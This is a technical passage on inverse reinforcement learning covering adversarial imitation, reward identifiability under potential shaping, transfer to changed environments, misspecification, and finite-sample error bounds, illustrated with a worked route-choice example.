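"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" uses a penalty that allows any negative cost. For each demonstrated action with cost c, the penalty is −c − log(1 − exp(c)), which is lowest at c = −ln 2 and infinite at zero. Up to a constant, its conjugate is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between the policy's occupancy ρ and the demonstrator's occupancy ρ_E. The conjugate also equals the best score of a classifier that tries to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. The best classifier gives each action the probability D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E) of coming from the policy, and the cost of the action is log D.

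If the current policy is the most random one that matches the driver's features, this rule gives the left turn a cost of −1.10, the right turn −0.61, and C −0.81. The cost of B approaches zero, the highest allowed value, because the driver never took it, whereas exact occupancy matching needed an infinite cost. In the goal example, the rule still treats luck as preference. Success occurs in 70 percent of the driver's record and 50 percent of the model's trips, so the classifier gives reaching the goal a cost 0.41 lower than missing it.

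Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, alternates between improving a neural network classifier and improving the policy against it. On nine simulated control tasks with varying numbers of demonstrations, it nearly always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On a humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while copying the expert's actions by supervised learning never exceeded 60 percent. Supervised learning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial algorithm on one task, a reaching arm. Matching linear feature expectations did worse than acting at random on a four-legged robot.

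The reaching arm was also the only task where causal entropy had any weight. With four demonstrations, a weight of 0.001 produced a statistically significant improvement. The weight was zero on the other eight tasks, so the results support the choice of penalty but provide little evidence about maximum entropy.

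## What convexity does and does not say about the reward

When the reward is linear, the dual loss is convex in the weights. Convexity guarantees much more about the search and the fitted behavior than about the reward. Each guarantee requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite weights, which for some records happens only after the modeler adds a tolerance or a penalty.

### What a minimum guarantees

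A convex loss has no false minima. As the derivation of the gradient showed, the loss at any θ′ satisfies, for every θ,

g(θ′) ≥ g(θ) + (θ′ − θ)·(m_θ − m).

If the slope m_θ − m is zero, the right side equals g(θ), so no other weights have a lower loss. A search that stops at such a θ has found the minimum.

The starting point affects how long the search takes but not the loss it reaches. A driver's weight ends at ln 2 whether it starts at −3 or 3, if the steps are small enough. The slope of the loss is the model's feature counts minus the demonstrator's, so the counts match at the minimum unless the modeler has added a penalty.

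The minimum also determines the policy. Suppose two weight vectors θ and θ′ both reach the lowest loss. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is, as before, the relative entropy from the trajectory distribution of the policy at θ to that of the policy at θ′. The slope at θ is zero and the two losses are equal, so the relative entropy is zero and the two policies produce the same distribution over trajectories. They therefore agree in every state the agent can reach, and what they do in other states doesn't affect the trajectories.

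Nothing in this argument shows that θ and θ′ are equal.

### Two features for one preference

Suppose that each of the driver's three routes is two miles long, and that any mile not on the main road is on side streets. The modeler adds side-street miles as a second feature, also counted on the last move, with 2 for route A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A route with f main-road miles then earns

θ_main f + θ_side (2 − f) = (θ_main − θ_side) f + 2θ_side.

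The last term is the same for every route, so it cancels in the softmax. Only the difference between the weights affects behavior, and matching 10/7 main-road miles requires that difference to be ln 2.

The weights (0.69, 0) describe a driver who enjoys main roads and is indifferent to side streets. The weights (0, −0.69) describe one who dislikes side streets, and (−1, −1.69) one who dislikes all driving but minds main roads less. All three give the routes probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 and have a loss of 0.956.

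The starting point determines which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. The two features always have opposite mismatches, so each step raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, and their sum never changes. A search from (0, 0) ends at (0.35, −0.35), and a search from (1, 0) ends at (0.85, 0.15). The two fits predict the same trips, but the first implies that the driver dislikes side streets and the second implies that the driver likes them.

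A squared penalty makes the solution unique because it favors the shortest weight vector, which has equal and opposite weights, but this choice comes from the penalty and not from the trips. Equal tolerances on the two features do not make the solution unique. Their penalty depends on |θ_main| + |θ_side|, which equals the difference between the weights when the main-road weight is positive and the side-street weight is negative, so all such pairs with the same difference have the same penalty.

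The choice of weights matters once the options change. If a new one-mile main road opened from the start straight to the destination, the weights (0.35, −0.35) would give it a probability of 0.29, while (−1, −1.69) would give it 0.61, because a driver with those weights wants a short trip.

### Potential shaping

The two features above always add up to 2, which is a special case of a more general ambiguity. Choose any number ψ_t(s) for each state and move, with ψ equal to zero after the last move, and change the reward of each action by

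u_t(s, a) = ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}(s′) | s, a].

This change is called potential shaping, and ψ is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 and showed that it leaves ordinary optimal policies unchanged. Gleave and Toyer prove the same for soft-optimal policies.

Behavior stays the same because all soft action values in a state rise by the same amount, which leaves the softmax unchanged. This follows from the backward recursion. On the last move, every action in state s gains ψ(s), so the soft value of s rises by ψ(s). On the move before, an action gains ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}] from its changed reward and E[ψ_{t+1}] from the higher soft values that follow, for a total of ψ_t(s).

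Adding 1 to both the main-road and side-street weights gives an extra reward of 2 for left, B and C and none for right. This is shaping with a potential of 2 at both the start and the junction.

A feature that looks useful can also be shaping. Suppose a feature counts +1 for turning right and −1 for taking either B or C. It varies from move to move and is not a multiple of main-road miles, but its total is zero on every trip, so no record can determine its weight.

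### Why flat directions are the same at every θ

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions in which the loss has zero curvature are exactly the weight changes that leave the trajectories unchanged, and that these directions are the same at every θ. The proof uses the formula for the curvature in a direction ξ (at temperature 1),

E[Σ (ξ·A_t(s_t, a_t))²],

where A is the feature advantage, the amount by which an action changes expected future feature counts. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. Changing the weights by ξ adds h(s, a) = ξ·φ(s, a) to the reward. If ξ·A is zero, then h(s, a) plus the expected later h is the same for every action in s. Call this common value ψ_t(s). Then h(s, a) = ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}(s′) | s, a], which is potential shaping.

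Conversely, shaping has zero advantage under every policy. A soft-optimal policy also gives every action a positive probability at any finite θ, so the states an agent can reach do not depend on θ. A direction that is flat at one θ is therefore flat at all of them. (A reward change confined to states the agent can never reach is also flat.)

A modeler can use this result before fitting anything. The curvature matrix at θ = 0 requires no demonstrations, and its zero-curvature directions are the combinations of weights that no record from this decision process can determine. For main-road and side-street miles, the matrix at zero is 2/3 times

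| | Main road | Side streets |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1 | −1 |
| Side streets | −1 | 1 |

and the direction (1, 1) has zero curvature. If the matrix has no such direction, any record with a finite minimum has a unique solution. The amount of curvature in the other directions does vary with θ, so a well-measured weight at θ = 0 may be poorly measured at the solution.

More demonstrations do not help determine the weights along a flat direction, because moving the weights that way does not change the probability of any trajectory. This follows from the curvature matrix, which at temperature 1 equals the Fisher information of a trajectory and so measures how strongly these probabilities respond to the weights.

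Along a flat direction, the loss is linear. In a deterministic world with one starting state, it is constant, because shaping adds the same total to every trip. In a random world, demonstrations with lucky outcomes can give the loss a nonzero slope along that direction, and then it has no minimum. This happened with the agent that had only one action and reached the goal on 7 of 10 trips.

### A perfect fit on a changed map

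People often fit a reward to predict behavior under conditions nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied little, past data could not show the effect of cutting it. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher gas tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A good fit to observed behavior is not enough to justify using a reward for this kind of prediction.

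In the driver's example, a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still fail. Suppose a longer record shows routes A, B and C in the proportions 1, 2 and 4, so the driver turns right with probability 6/7 and takes C at the junction with probability 2/3. The modeler gives each of the four moves its own feature and therefore its own reward. One solution sets each reward to the log of the move's demonstrated probability: ln(1/7) for left, ln(6/7) for right, ln(1/3) for B and ln(2/3) for C. All soft values are then zero, as with any log-probability reward, so the softmax returns exactly the demonstrated probabilities. The loss is 0.956, the lowest possible.

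Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any other reward with the same soft-optimal policy differs from this log-policy reward only by potential shaping, with the soft values as the potential. For example, turning right earns 0 under the main-road reward and ln(6/7) under the log-policy reward. The difference, ln 7 − ln 6, is the soft value of the start minus that of the junction.

Suppose the city rebuilds the first intersection so that left leads to the junction and right goes directly to the destination by side streets. The main-road reward is 0 for the direct route, ln 2 for route B and 2 ln 2 for route C. The exponentials are 1, 2 and 4, so route C has probability 4/7, as before. The driver now turns left on six trips out of seven, because left leads to the main road.

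Under the log-policy reward, the direct route earns ln(6/7). Turning left earns ln(1/7) + ln(1/3) = ln(1/21) if the driver then takes B, and ln(1/7) + ln(2/3) = ln(2/21) if she takes C. The exponentials, 18/21, 1/21 and 2/21, add up to 1, so they are already the route probabilities. Route C now has probability 2/21, because the model still gives turning right a probability of 6/7 even though right no longer leads to the main road. The log-policy reward records the driver's turns but not her reasons for them, so it fails in the same way as a robot that copies "turn right at this intersection".

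Other solutions give different predictions. The table shows the rewards of the four moves and the probability of route C before and after the change.

| Reward | Left | Right | B | C | P(C), old map | P(C), new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road miles | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Left and B fixed at zero | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Gradient descent from zero | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
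| Log of the policy | −1.95 | −0.15 | −1.10 | −0.41 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

If we shape the main-road reward with potential k at the junction, the probability of C on the new map becomes 4/(6 + exp(−2k)). Rewards that fit the old map perfectly can therefore give C any probability between 0 and 2/3 on the new map. The probability cannot exceed 2/3 because, under every one of these rewards, the policy takes C on two of every three visits to the junction.

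### Which predictions survive

Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under all transition probabilities, while Rawat and Rust write that equivalent rewards predict different behavior when the transition probabilities change. Both are correct because the rewards have different forms. Gleave and Toyer let the reward depend on the state the agent actually reaches, so the shaping term depends on it too. If an action no longer leads to the junction, its reward no longer includes the junction's potential. Rawat and Rust let the reward depend only on the state and action, so the shaping term is an average over next states under the old transition probabilities. On the driver's new map, the reward for turning right still includes the adjustment for a junction that the turn no longer leads to.

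Predictions are safe if the remaining actions lead where they did before. If roadworks closed the left turn on the old map, all four rewards in the table would predict C with probability 2/3. If a toll lowered the reward for route C by one unit, all four would predict that the probability of C falls from 0.57 to 0.33. The shaping terms still cancel in both cases because neither change affects where the actions lead. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who identify broader classes of predictions that hold even though the reward is only partly known.

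### Assumptions that settle the reward

Rawat and Rust explain the ambiguity by counting. A reward has one number for each action in each state, but a policy has one fewer free number per state because its probabilities add up to 1. The potential is the missing number in each state. The driver's four rewards therefore correspond to two free probabilities and two potentials.

Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, as in the second row of the table. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can still fit the observed policy perfectly but mispredict what happens after a change.

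Choosing a short list of features makes the same kind of assumption, but it is harder to notice. With main-road miles as the only feature, no change in the weight amounts to shaping, the curvature is 26/49, and ln 2 is the only solution. But the prediction of 4/7 on the new map is only as reliable as the modeler's belief that the driver cares only about main-road miles, and the old trips give no evidence for this belief over the other rows of the table.

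Another restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. Gleave and Toyer show that, in some deterministic worlds, the soft-optimal policy then determines the reward up to a constant. If two state-only rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, they differ by a potential in the current state and a potential in the next state. This difference cannot depend on the action, so all the states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one move, or if a chain of such links connects them. If every pair of states is linked, the potential is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

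The condition can fail in ordinary-looking environments. On a checkerboard where every move goes to an adjacent square, each move leads to a square of the other color, so squares of different colors are never linked. Adding an action that stays in place links them all. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, satisfy the condition.

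The restriction also limits what the reward can express. Routes B and C both go from the junction to the destination, so a state-only reward cannot favor either one, and the model would predict an even split of the trips from the junction. To allow any other split, the modeler would have to make the two roads separate states.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses this idea and, like generative adversarial imitation learning, takes its reward from a classifier. Gleave and Toyer show that, at the ideal solution, an unrestricted reward of this kind equals the log of the demonstrator's policy, which is the worst row of the table. The method therefore splits the reward into a state-only part and a separate shaping part that absorbs the dependence on the old transitions. In deterministic worlds with linked states, the state-only part then equals a true state-only reward up to a constant.

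Zeng and colleagues tested such transfers on a simulated four-legged robot. They learned rewards from one demonstration on the normal robot, then used those rewards to train a disabled version of it.

| Source of the reward | Score on the disabled robot |
|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 130 |
| f-IRL | 156 |
| Zeng and colleagues' state-only reward | 188 |
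| True reward | 320 |

Zeng and colleagues' state-only reward did best among the learned rewards but reached less than 60 percent of the score obtained with the true reward. IQ-Learn failed completely, which they attribute to its soft action values depending on the original robot's dynamics. The table omits their own reward on states and actions, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from restricting the reward to states.

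### Watching the same agent in two worlds

Data from a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. A reward change is then undetectable only if it amounts to shaping under both sets of transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant.

In the driver's case, the old map leaves two potentials undetermined, one at the start and one at the junction. On the new map, the probability of C is 4/(6 + exp(−2k)), which is different for each k, so if she takes C on 4/7 of her trips there, k must be zero. The potential at the start adds the same amount to both first turns on either map, so it has no effect on her choices and no observation can reveal it.

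The number of trips the modeler needs to distinguish the two rewards depends on how much the two environments differ. Suppose that, in the second environment, turning right leads to the junction on nine days out of ten and straight to the destination by side streets on the tenth. Under the main-road reward, turning right is then worth 0.9 × ln 6, or 1.61, and has a probability of 0.834. Under the log-policy reward, its probability is still 0.857, because the junction has a soft value of zero. The modeler would need about 1,000 trips for this difference to reach two standard errors. On the rebuilt map, the two rewards give the left turn probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7, so a handful of trips would be enough.

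The data must also cover the relevant states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their 2024 guarantee for recovering reward weights assumes that the demonstrations cover every state sufficiently. Their 2026 paper drops that assumption and weights errors by the curvature of the loss, so errors in nearly flat directions receive little weight. That is reasonable for predicting behavior on the same map, but the same errors may matter much more on a new map.

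Agents with different discount factors can help in a similar way. Rawat and Rust report that Yao and colleagues (2024) identify both rewards and discount factors from experts with different planning horizons. For example, a second driver with the same four rewards might discount her second move by 0.9. This has the same effect on her first turn as a 10 percent chance of missing the junction, so the probability of a right turn is again 0.834 under the main-road reward and 0.857 under the log-policy reward.

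If the modeler does not know the second driver's discount, that driver's first turn supplies only one number, which in a world this small is not enough to infer both the discount and the junction's potential.

### When the reward is not linear in its weights

Suppose the reward r_w(s, a) is non-linear in the weights w, as in a neural network. The loss is still the soft value at the start minus the average demonstrated reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this loss is convex in the table of reward values, so any non-convexity in w must come from the map from weights to rewards.

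When the reward is nonlinear in the weights, its gradient with respect to them, ∇r_w, replaces the feature vector in the gradient of the loss. This reward gradient changes with the weights, so a zero loss gradient no longer means that any fixed set of feature counts matches.

Differentiating again gives

∇²L(w) = E_w[Σ A_t A_tᵀ] + E_w[Σ ∇²r_w] − (demonstrated average of Σ ∇²r_w),

where E_w is the average under the model's policy and A is now the advantage computed from ∇r_w. The first term can never be negative in any direction. The other two cancel if the reward is linear, since ∇²r_w is then zero, or if the model takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does. Otherwise their difference can be negative and outweigh the first term.

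For example, a modeler who is sure that the driver likes main roads might write the driver's weight as θ = w² to keep it nonnegative. At w = 0, the first term is zero, and the others give 2 × (1 − 10/7) = −6/7. The loss has zero slope there and curves downward, so a search that starts at exactly w = 0 never moves, even though the model's mileage there is 1 and the driver's is 10/7. The loss has two minima, at w = ±0.83, both with θ = ln 2.

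The loss can also have false minima. A common unit in neural networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose such a unit gives a route with f main-road miles the reward max(0, wf − 3), and the data are the original seven trips, two on A and five on C. For every w below 1.5, all three routes have zero reward and the loss is ln 3, or 1.099. The slope there is zero, so a search that follows the slope from w = 1 stops immediately. The lowest loss, 0.796, is at w = 2.30, where C has reward ln 5 and the other routes have zero reward.

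At this minimum, the model takes A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. It takes C as often as the driver does, because only C's reward depends on w there, but its mean mileage is 11/7 instead of the driver's 10/7. The model is therefore no longer guaranteed to earn the same expected reward as the driver whatever the true weights are. If the driver's true reward is −1/2 per mile, she averages −5/7 per trip and the model averages −11/14.

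### What the theory still guarantees

Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a linear reward and discounting over an infinite horizon, their maximum likelihood problem is the dual of maximum causal entropy and the two have the same optimal value. The theorem sets the log-likelihood equal to the entropy, but it should be minus the entropy. For the driver, the log-likelihood is −0.956 and the entropy is 0.956. The theorem applies to the expert's true distribution, not to a finite record.

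For a non-linear reward, the alternating algorithm guarantees only that the slope approaches zero and that the average distance between the current policy and the soft-optimal one shrinks. The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the weights, so it doesn't cover the unit in the example, which has a kink.

Even where the theorem applies, a point with zero gradient may be a poor fit. In the w² example, the gradient is zero at w = 0, so a search that starts there satisfies the theorem's conclusion immediately but learns nothing.

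Gleave and Toyer note that non-linear rewards lack the feature-matching justification but still appear to perform well in practice. Zeng and colleagues trained on a single demonstration for each of five simulated robots, and on each robot, one of the two versions of their method learned the best policy. On a one-legged hopper, the version with a reward on states and actions scored 3,122, compared with 3,593 for the expert and 20 for a policy trained to copy the expert's actions. These scores measure behavior on the robot that supplied the demonstration, so they do not test whether the reward is right. A flexible network can come close to the log-policy reward, which would score just as well on that robot.

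Rawat and Rust report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) use a dual form of the equation for the soft values to avoid solving the decision process repeatedly. Their method allows neural-network rewards, and they report that it makes estimation up to 1,000 times faster.

### Kernel rewards

Kernel methods allow a reward that is highly non-linear in the situation z but still linear in its weights. The reward is a weighted sum of similarities to reference situations, r(z) = Σ α_i k(z, z_i), where the kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two situations are. The kernel corresponds to a long, possibly infinite, list of features, and matching all of them leads to the same kind of dual problem as before.

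*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) applies a kernel reward to large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of the others. In a simulated traffic game, drivers' preferences reversed depending on the state of the road network, which a reward linear in a few fixed features struggles to represent. The kernel reward cut the error in the recovered policy more than tenfold compared with a linear reward with a similar number of parameters.

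With an infinite horizon and discounting, they maximize a log-likelihood by gradient ascent. For a finite horizon in which the population's distribution changes over time, they prove that the problem has no log-likelihood form and instead minimize the convex dual, with a convergence guarantee. Alkır and colleagues extend the infinite-horizon method to long-run average rewards. They prove that gradient ascent with a fixed step size converges for kernel rewards, and that the dual is strongly convex for linear rewards, meaning its curvature stays above a positive bound.

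Both papers assume that the modeler knows the expert's feature expectations exactly, but here the modeler has a record of only seven trips. A kernel rich enough to distinguish 0, 1 and 2 main-road miles can give each of the driver's routes its own total reward, so matching all the kernel's features means matching the observed route frequencies. The driver never took B in those trips, so the weights would again grow without limit unless the modeler penalizes the size of the reward function.

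## Misspecified models and the number of demonstrations needed

Demonstrators are rarely soft-optimal for a reward that is linear in the modeler's features. The driver never took route B on her seven trips, although every finite weight on main-road miles gives B a positive probability. The fit still returns a weight for such a driver. More trips make that weight converge by reducing sampling error, but they don't correct the error from the misspecified model.

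### The closest model in relative entropy

Suppose m is the demonstrator's true feature expectation rather than an average over a few trips. At temperature 1, the dual loss then equals the demonstrator's causal entropy plus the relative entropy from the demonstrator's trajectory distribution to the model's. Only the relative entropy depends on θ, so minimizing the loss gives the soft-optimal policy closest to the demonstrator in relative entropy.

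Suppose the driver's long-run frequencies are the same as those in her record, with an entropy of 0.598. The closest model is then the match with the highest entropy, which is 0.357 away from those frequencies. More data would not reduce this gap, because no weight on main-road miles gives a closer model.

This relative entropy is an average over the demonstrator's own trips, so it is unaffected by the model's behavior in states she never visits, but it is large when the model gives a low probability to something she often does. The fitted model gives B a probability of 2/7, which hurts the fit only because it leaves less probability for A and C.

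Adding the feature that equals 1 on route B would close the gap completely, but it would also lower the weight θ on main-road miles from 0.69 to 0.46. With the new feature, exp(2θ) would have to equal the ratio of C to A trips, which is 5/2. The old weight had to fit both how often she takes C instead of A and how rarely she takes B.

When the model is misspecified, the fitted weight also depends on the map. Suppose the driver has two moods that the observer cannot see. On two trips in seven she wants as few main-road miles as possible, and on the other five she wants as many as possible. If roadworks close the left turn, she takes B in the first mood and C in the second, so C has a probability of 5/7. The old weight predicts 2/3, and refitting would give a weight of ln(5/2), or about 0.92. The fitted weight changes even though her preferences are the same on both maps, because no single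 weight describes them.

### Five noisy helicopter flights

Ziebart and colleagues tested learning from imperfect demonstrations on a simulated helicopter, using five 100-step flights by an optimal hover controller with noise added to its actions. Under the true cost, the controller learned by maximum margin planning performed poorly, while the one learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better.

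Rawat and Rust explain that margin methods require the demonstration to earn more reward than every alternative by a fixed margin. The driver's record cannot meet this requirement, because under any nonzero weight some single route earns more than her mixture of A and C.

The improvement over the demonstrations follows from the linear dynamics and quadratic cost. In that setting, the soft-optimal policy adds random noise to the actions of the optimal controller for the learned cost. This noisy policy matches the demonstrations' average squares and products of states and actions, so it has the same true cost as they do. Independent noise can only increase the average squares, so removing it never raises the true cost, as long as that cost penalizes deviations.

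An example with a single decision shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. A pilot makes one correction, which leaves the helicopter a distance y to the right of its target, and the only feature is y². Suppose the pilot's errors are random, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so y² averages 0.25. The soft-optimal policy that matches this average is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and the weight on y² is −2. The optimal controller for this reward always ends at y = 0, so it outperforms the pilot.

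Now suppose the pilot always ends exactly 0.5 to the right. The average of y² is again 0.25, so the fit is the same, and the model represents a consistent habit as random error. The relative entropy from this pilot to any soft-optimal policy is infinite, because a normal distribution gives any single point zero probability. The fitted feature still matches perfectly. If the pilot wants to be on target, the learned controller is still an improvement, but if the pilot keeps to the right on purpose to stay clear of a mast, the controller flies worse than the pilot. A modeler can detect the problem by comparing a feature that was not in the fit, such as the average of y, which is 0.5 for the pilot and 0 for the model.

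The helicopter experiment is weak evidence about demonstrators whose goals the features miss, because the true and learned costs were both quadratic and the noisy controller was already close to a soft-optimal policy. Ziebart and colleagues used linearized dynamics, tested one task against one competing method, and reported the results only as a chart of average costs. They did not try regressing actions on states, which would probably have recovered the hover controller from the 500 recorded moves, since the noise averages out. The experiment is still good evidence against requiring noisy demonstrations to be optimal.

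### How the error shrinks with more trips

A record of n independent trips gives average counts m̂ that differ from m by chance. The loss computed from the record is g(θ) − θ·(m̂ − m), which is the true loss plus a slight tilt. The tilt moves the lowest point from the best weights θ* to the fitted weights θ̂. Let H* be the curvature matrix at θ*. If the tilt is small,

θ̂ − θ* ≈ H*⁻¹ (m̂ − m),

and the true loss at θ̂ exceeds its minimum by about half of (m̂ − m)ᵀ H*⁻¹ (m̂ − m). Let Σ be the covariance matrix of one trip's feature counts under the demonstrator's policy, so that m̂ has covariance Σ/n. Averaging over possible records gives

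expected excess loss ≈ d*/(2n), where d* = trace(Σ H*⁻¹).

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and d* is called the effective dimension. With one feature, d* is the variance of the demonstrated count divided by the curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall this result from classical large-sample theory before proving a version for finite records.

The table applies it to three drivers whose frequencies all average 10/7 miles. They share a best weight of ln 2 and a curvature of 26/49.

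| True frequencies of A, B, C | Variance of mileage | d* | Standard error of the weight, 100 trips | Expected excess loss, 100 trips | Distance to the closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 (soft-optimal) | 26/49 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 2/7, 0, 5/7 (as in the record) | 40/49 | 20/13 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.357 |
| 0, 4/7, 3/7 (always right) | 12/49 | 6/13 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.273 |

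The third driver's weight is the easiest to estimate, even though her routes are far from anything the model can produce, so a small standard error doesn't mean the model is good. For the second driver, the chance error is already much smaller than the model error after 100 trips.

Computing standard errors from the curvature alone gives 0.14 for all three drivers. The correct formula divides √(variance/n) by the curvature, using the variance of the recorded counts. For the original seven trips it gives 0.64, so the estimate of 0.69 is barely distinguishable from zero.

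When the demonstrator is soft-optimal and transitions are deterministic, d* equals the number of features (times the temperature, if that is not 1). Each extra feature then adds about 1/(2n) to the expected excess loss, so it is worth including only if it lowers the closest model's loss by more than that. The route B feature lowers it by 0.357 and is worth adding after very few trips, while a feature that lowers it by 0.001 is worth adding only after about 500. By this rule, the Pittsburgh taxi study, with 22 features and roughly 1,850 training trips, has an expected excess loss of about 0.006 per trip.

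### Guarantees for a finite record

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound that holds for a finite number of demonstrations n, whereas large-sample formulas do not show how many are needed. They assume a reward linear in bounded features, a cap on the length of the weight vector, a positive temperature and independent demonstrations. They also assume that the curvature at the best weights is at least some λ > 0 in every direction, which rules out features that amount to potential shaping. The demonstrator need not be soft-optimal.

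At temperature 1, write B for the largest size of the total feature count and δ for the accepted chance of failure. Once n passes a threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess relative entropy is at most a constant times

d* ln(1/δ)/n + B² ln²(1/δ)/(λn²).

The same bound holds for the squared error of the weights if each direction counts in proportion to its curvature. The unsquared error still shrinks like 1/√n.

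The proof analyzes the tilted loss. The limit on how fast the curvature can change, which also governs Newton steps, keeps it within a factor of e of its value at θ* throughout a neighborhood of θ*. Within that neighborhood, the error in the weights is at most a constant times the error in the counts. A Bernstein-type inequality, which uses both the variance and the range of the counts, bounds the error in the counts. The threshold on n ensures that the fitted weights lie in the neighborhood.

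With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the threshold for a soft-optimal driver is about 560 trips. At that number of trips, the theorem guarantees an excess relative entropy of at most 0.06, while the large-sample average is 0.0009. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks, but it would be a poor guide to how many trips to collect.

Earlier results gave a slower rate, of order 1/√n. Zeng and colleagues, for example, show that for rewards between 0 and C and a discount factor γ, the dual objective on a finite record differs from the true likelihood by at most C/(1 − γ) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerances from Hoeffding's inequality give a bound of the same order.

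Such bounds compare the two losses at one weight, where they differ by θ·(m̂ − m), typically 0.05 for the driver with 100 trips. But the fitted and best weights are close together, so the differences at those two weights almost cancel, leaving (θ̂ − θ*)·(m̂ − m). Both factors shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n. At 100 trips the product averages 0.01, and the excess loss is half of that. Reducing the excess loss tenfold therefore takes ten times as many trips, rather than the 100 times as many that a 1/√n rate would require.

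In the simplest setting, with soft-optimal demonstrators and rewards linear in d features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that no estimator can improve on the faster rate, even one that knows the true weights up to a small neighborhood. For any estimator and any sufficiently large n, some weights in that neighborhood make its squared error, measured by curvature, at least cβd/n with probability at least one half, where β is the temperature and c is a fixed positive constant.

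The proof of the lower bound places at least 8^d weight vectors in the neighborhood. The vectors are far enough apart that an accurate estimator could distinguish them, but so close that n trips carry too little information to do so. The constant c is only about 0.00014, so for the driver with 100 trips, the bound excludes only errors below about 0.002. When the demonstrator is soft-optimal and transitions are deterministic, the lower and upper bounds depend on n and d in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors.

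### Copying the policy instead

Behavioral cloning fits the action probabilities directly by maximum likelihood, without a reward or knowledge of the transitions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved an error bound for it that also shrinks like 1/n, if the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and is not too rich. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P − √Q)², which never exceeds 2 or the relative entropy. Unlike the relative entropy, it stays finite when the fitted policy gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does. The squared Hellinger distance between the driver's observed frequencies and the fitted model is 0.318.

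For a policy class that is log-linear in d features, cloning has the same d/n rate as inverse reinforcement learning with d reward features, so knowing the transitions does not by itself reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, the choice depends on which class describes the demonstrator with fewer parameters. Inverse reinforcement learning is preferable if a few reward features explain the behavior but the policy is hard to write down directly, while cloning is preferable if a simple policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and no available reward produces it.

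Route choice on a large road network illustrates the first case. For a single destination, a table of turn probabilities for Pittsburgh would have about 600,000 free entries, since the network has 900,000 possible turns and the probabilities on each of its 300,000 segments add up to 1. If both models contained the truth, the d/(2n) rule would give an expected excess of 0.01 after 1,100 trips for the model with 22 reward weights and after 30 million for the table. The three-route driver illustrates the second case. Two probabilities describe her policy completely, so cloning approaches her true frequencies, while the mileage model stays 0.357 away.

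A poor model of the trajectories matters less if the modeler cares only about reward. If the true reward is linear in the chosen features, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a term of order 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, plus a term proportional to the temperature. This bound holds however much the learned policy's trajectories differ from the demonstrator's.

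Cloning has no such protection when small mistakes build up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie for continuous actions. It shows that methods that ignore the transitions and return smooth policies with a fixed amount of noise make errors that, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the horizon. A method that plans with the true transitions avoids this if the reward class contains the true reward and the demonstrations determine the feature counts. Neither approach is sure to work in a new environment, because a learned reward may partly reflect the old transitions and fail there as a cloned policy does.

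The two approaches can also be combined. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate the policy by penalized maximum likelihood, then reconstruct a reward from it by least squares. They bound the policy's excess relative entropy for finite samples and derive convergence rates for the reward. The rates depend on the richness of the policy class, the strength of the entropy term and the amount of data. Many rewards explain the same policy, and the least-squares criterion selects one of them, so how useful the reward is for prediction on a new map depends on which one is selected.

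### The unsolved case of random transitions

Random transitions make feature matching less efficient. For a soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1, luck adds a part Σ_luck to the variance of the counts on top of the curvature, so

d* = d + trace(Σ_luck H*⁻¹).

Maximum likelihood has an effective dimension of exactly d in the same setting.

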